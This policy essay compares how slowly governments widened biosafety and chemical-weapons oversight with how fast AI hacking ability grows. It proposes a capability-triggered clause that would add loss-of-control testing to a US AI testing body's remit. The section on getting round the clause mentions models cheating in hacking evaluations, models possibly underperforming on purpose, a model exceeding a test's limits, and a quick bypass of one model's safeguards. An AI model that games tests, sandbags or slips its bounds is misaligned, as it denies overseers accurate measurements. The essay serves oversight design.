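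| Wider nuclear inspections | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 1997 − 1991 = 6 years |
| Listing of Novichoks | Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | Listing takes effect, June 2020 | June 2020 − March 2018 = 27 months |
| For comparison: AI hacking ability | A model first beats the UK institute's small test network, April 2026 | Models beat its hardest network, December 2026 | December − April = 8 months |

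The AI models took less time than any of the governments did, but the comparison is rough, partly because most of the dates can be disputed.

### Where to start and stop counting

After the dispute over the bird flu papers, the US health department adopted an interim review process in 2013 that covered only H5N1. In 2017, the White House issued general guidance and the department then adopted a broader framework, according to ASPR's official *History of Research Oversight Policies*. The delay was six years if counted to the framework, or five years and one month if counted to the guidance, which came out in January. The Congressional Research Service found that no other agency developed a framework. Even the health department reviewed only four projects under the new system, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

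The 2025 order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a new policy on gain-of-function research. They took 441 days, so they were 321 days late. The policy then gave agencies another 180 days to issue detailed guidance, which extends the process to 16 January 2027, more than 20 months after the order. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported a start date of mid-November 2026, which would be about 18 months after the order. Counting from the order also understates the delay, because experts had warned about such research since at least 2004. However, the government suspended funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime.

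The delay in ending gene therapy reviews is different because that remit was shrinking. Researchers lost time because NIH was slow, but no new danger went unreviewed as a result. NIH had adopted much of the advice by 2016.

A long delay does the most harm if the danger arrives before the rules. *Points to Consider* took three years, but it was finished three years before the RAC approved its first human trial.

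The eight months for AI are uncertain too. AISI had not yet built the harder network in April, so it could not have found out then whether a model could beat it. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that succeeded, by early September, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The ability therefore probably existed about five months after April, and AISI needed three more to build the test, run it and publish the result.

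AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a measure that depends less on a single test. The institute timed or estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then worked out the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend as well.

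If the length doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a delay of d months. Over the 14½ months it took to replace the gain-of-function policy, that factor is about 3.5 on the slower estimate and 8.5 on the faster one. Over three years, the factors are about 23 and 200. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and the gap between the three-year figures is a good reason not to extend it that far. But even the lower figures mean that by the time officials finish a new remit, models could already be very different from the ones they had in mind.

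Greater capability does not necessarily mean greater risk. AISI ran its hardest test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a powerful model may do little harm while its developer controls who can use it. That control may not last long. In July 2026 AISI found that two open models, which anyone can download, had roughly the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that open models might not match the larger jumps of 2026 so quickly. No comparable series of measurements exists for loss of control.

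### Deciding in advance to change the rules

A government can save time by deciding in advance when it will reconsider a rule and what evidence it will use. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call this planned adaptation and set two conditions for it. The government must commit in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that re-examination.

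Many programmes meet only one condition. The US road safety agency published studies on the effects of its old rules, but its staff did not know of any rule that had changed as a result. Other agencies changed or dropped rules without finding out what the rules had achieved. Only five of the 32 American initiatives that McCray and colleagues examined met both conditions. They concerned air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed.

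Regulators rarely wanted planned adaptation. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A regulator that keeps changing its mind can also look weak, and it may seem unfair to make a company obey a rule that could soon disappear. Companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. Where planned adaptation existed, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it, as Congress did for air pollution. An AI testing body is therefore unlikely to write strict triggers for itself.

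All five programmes also separated the people who gathered the evidence from those who decided what to do about it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The two were once part of the same department. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice on the problem. Congress made the board independent the next year. Officials have since carried out more than 80% of its recommendations, although it cannot order anyone to follow them.

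These programmes mostly updated rules on dangers the agencies already handled, so they are weaker evidence that an agency can use planning to take on a new class of risk.

### Four tools and their records

Scheduled reviews have worked best for air pollution. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act require the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after people sued it, but it reviewed the standards for all six main pollutants, relaxing some and tightening others. The reviews also changed what the agency measured. It moved from visible smoke to particles smaller than 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and later 2.5 micrometres, as scientists learned that smaller particles did more harm. Congress paid for ten years of research timed to inform the reviews.

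By contrast, six of the 32 initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Part of the difference is probably that people could go to court over the air standards. The gain-of-function order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requires a review of the new policy at least every four years. It also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a missed review may have no consequences. Even if reviews happened on schedule, four years between them would be far too long for AI.

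An expiry date pressures officials only if someone influential dislikes what happens when it passes. The 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding had no fixed end date but created similar pressure. An agency could resume funding once it had adopted a review process that met the White House's terms, so scientists and their funders had a reason to want one. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that the health department adopted its framework after three years and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The NSABB's charter did have an expiry date, in April 2026, but by then the board was doing so little that hardly anyone had a reason to fight for its renewal.

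A capability trigger ties a new duty to a test result instead of a date. One such trigger, OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability, has already had an effect. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the threshold, and that it had strengthened its security and the testing of its safeguards. By September it had confirmed the rating and added further restrictions, including tighter isolation of the model and encryption of its stored versions. It was sensible to act before the result was certain, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured the model and chose the response, and it could change any of them.

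The last tool is a delegated power to amend definitions, which lets ministers or officials update a law without passing a new one. British ministers used such a power in 2001 to let the fertility regulator license stem cell research, a little over two years after the regulator asked for the change. NIH had even more freedom to amend its guidelines, yet it did not add synthetic genetic material until 2013. A power to amend saves time only if someone uses it, which is a good reason to combine it with a trigger.

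### A clause that widens a testing body's remit

Suppose Congress gave CAISSI, the US testing centre, a permanent basis in law, and wanted to add loss of control to its remit once models reached a certain level of ability. The law could include a clause like this one, in which the figures are only illustrative:

1. The capability is breaking into a well-defended test network without human help. A model has it if it succeeds in at least three of ten attempts, with its safeguards off, no deliberately planted way in, and up to $5,000 of computing for each attempt.
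2. CAISSI and an outside laboratory, which CAISSI does not choose, both test every leading model before release and any much-improved version afterwards. A success at either one counts.
3. The testers publish the result within 14 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
4. The wider remit takes effect 30 days after publication. The Commerce Secretary can postpone it once, by up to 60 days, and must publish the reasons.
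5. CAISSI can then test for loss of control, including in models that a developer uses only internally, with money that Congress has set aside in advance.
6. If six months pass without a published test, the remit widens anyway.

If AISI had been the outside laboratory, its result of 1 December 2026 would have widened CAISSI's remit on 31 December, or on 1 March 2027 if the Secretary had used the full postponement. The change would have taken at most 90 days, compared with 441 for the gain-of-function policy. Including the five months AISI spent building the network, the total would have been about eight months, so much of the remaining delay would come from making the test.

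The clause leaves measurement to the testers and gives the Secretary a limited power to delay. The remit widens if officials do nothing, so an official who wanted to prevent the change would have to do so openly. A false alarm would lead to unnecessary testing but would not take a product off the market, so Congress could set the threshold low.

Congress would probably have to base the trigger on an easier test than AISI's hardest network, because a trigger based on that network would have come too late for the incidents of July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest network, but it went beyond the limits of a test that month. A trigger based on the small network that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat in April would have widened the remit by the end of July at the latest. Congress could also add a second trigger for serious incidents, with investigators standing by as they do for air accidents,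 in case the first sign of danger came from an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

### How people could get round the clause

A developer could give testers a weaker version of its model than the one it planned to use, and versions of the same model can differ greatly. A later version of Mythos Preview beat AISI's small network twice as often as the first version had, and completed a second network that the first version had failed to complete. Testers would need a legal right to examine the final version. They did not have one in April 2026, when six hours of expert work gave AISI a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

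The test can also mislead. It might understate a model's ability if the model deliberately performs badly or the tester gives it too little computing time. It could also overstate that ability, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test could set off the trigger without having the skill. AISI found in July that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so somebody would have to read the records of each success before counting it.

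Officials who did not want the remit to grow could choose a test that no model was likely to pass. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A clause that named the Hard level might have taken effect in September, but one that named the Elite level would still not be in effect. An outside body should therefore approve the test. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already reviewed the design of AISI's hardest network.

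Tests also become outdated as models improve. AISI's hacking tasks became so easy for the best models that, without a tight cap on computing, AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the models could manage. Congress would have to pay for new tests before the old ones stopped being informative. In 1995, NIH stopped core funding for reviews of American nutrition standards, and experts now review them only when they can find sponsors. CAISSI could likewise be required to test for loss of control without the money to do it.

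### Making a remit harder to shrink

If officials can widen a remit in 90 days, their successors may be able to narrow it just as fast. The US government can drop rules on dangerous biology even faster. Universities had about a year to prepare for the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens, but NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying it out two days after President Trump ordered a replacement (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Trump wanted stricter control of this research, but a president who wanted weaker control could act just as quickly.

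Congress could reduce this risk by making the remit slower to narrow than to widen. The trigger would add loss of control to CAISSI's work within 90 days. To remove that topic, the Commerce Secretary would need a published review by outside scientists, public comment and a vote in Congress. The air pollution programme suggests that such protections need not make every rule permanent, since the government relaxed some standards after reviewing the evidence.

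Supporters of narrow remits would object that an oversight body could then keep a task for years after the danger had passed. A fixed review every two years would partly address this, if the outside scientists had to consider narrowing the remit as well as widening it. Companies would still face changing rules, but they would know the trigger in advance and could often tell from their own tests that it was close.

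These safeguards would have to be in a statute, because a president could cancel an executive order and its safeguards together.
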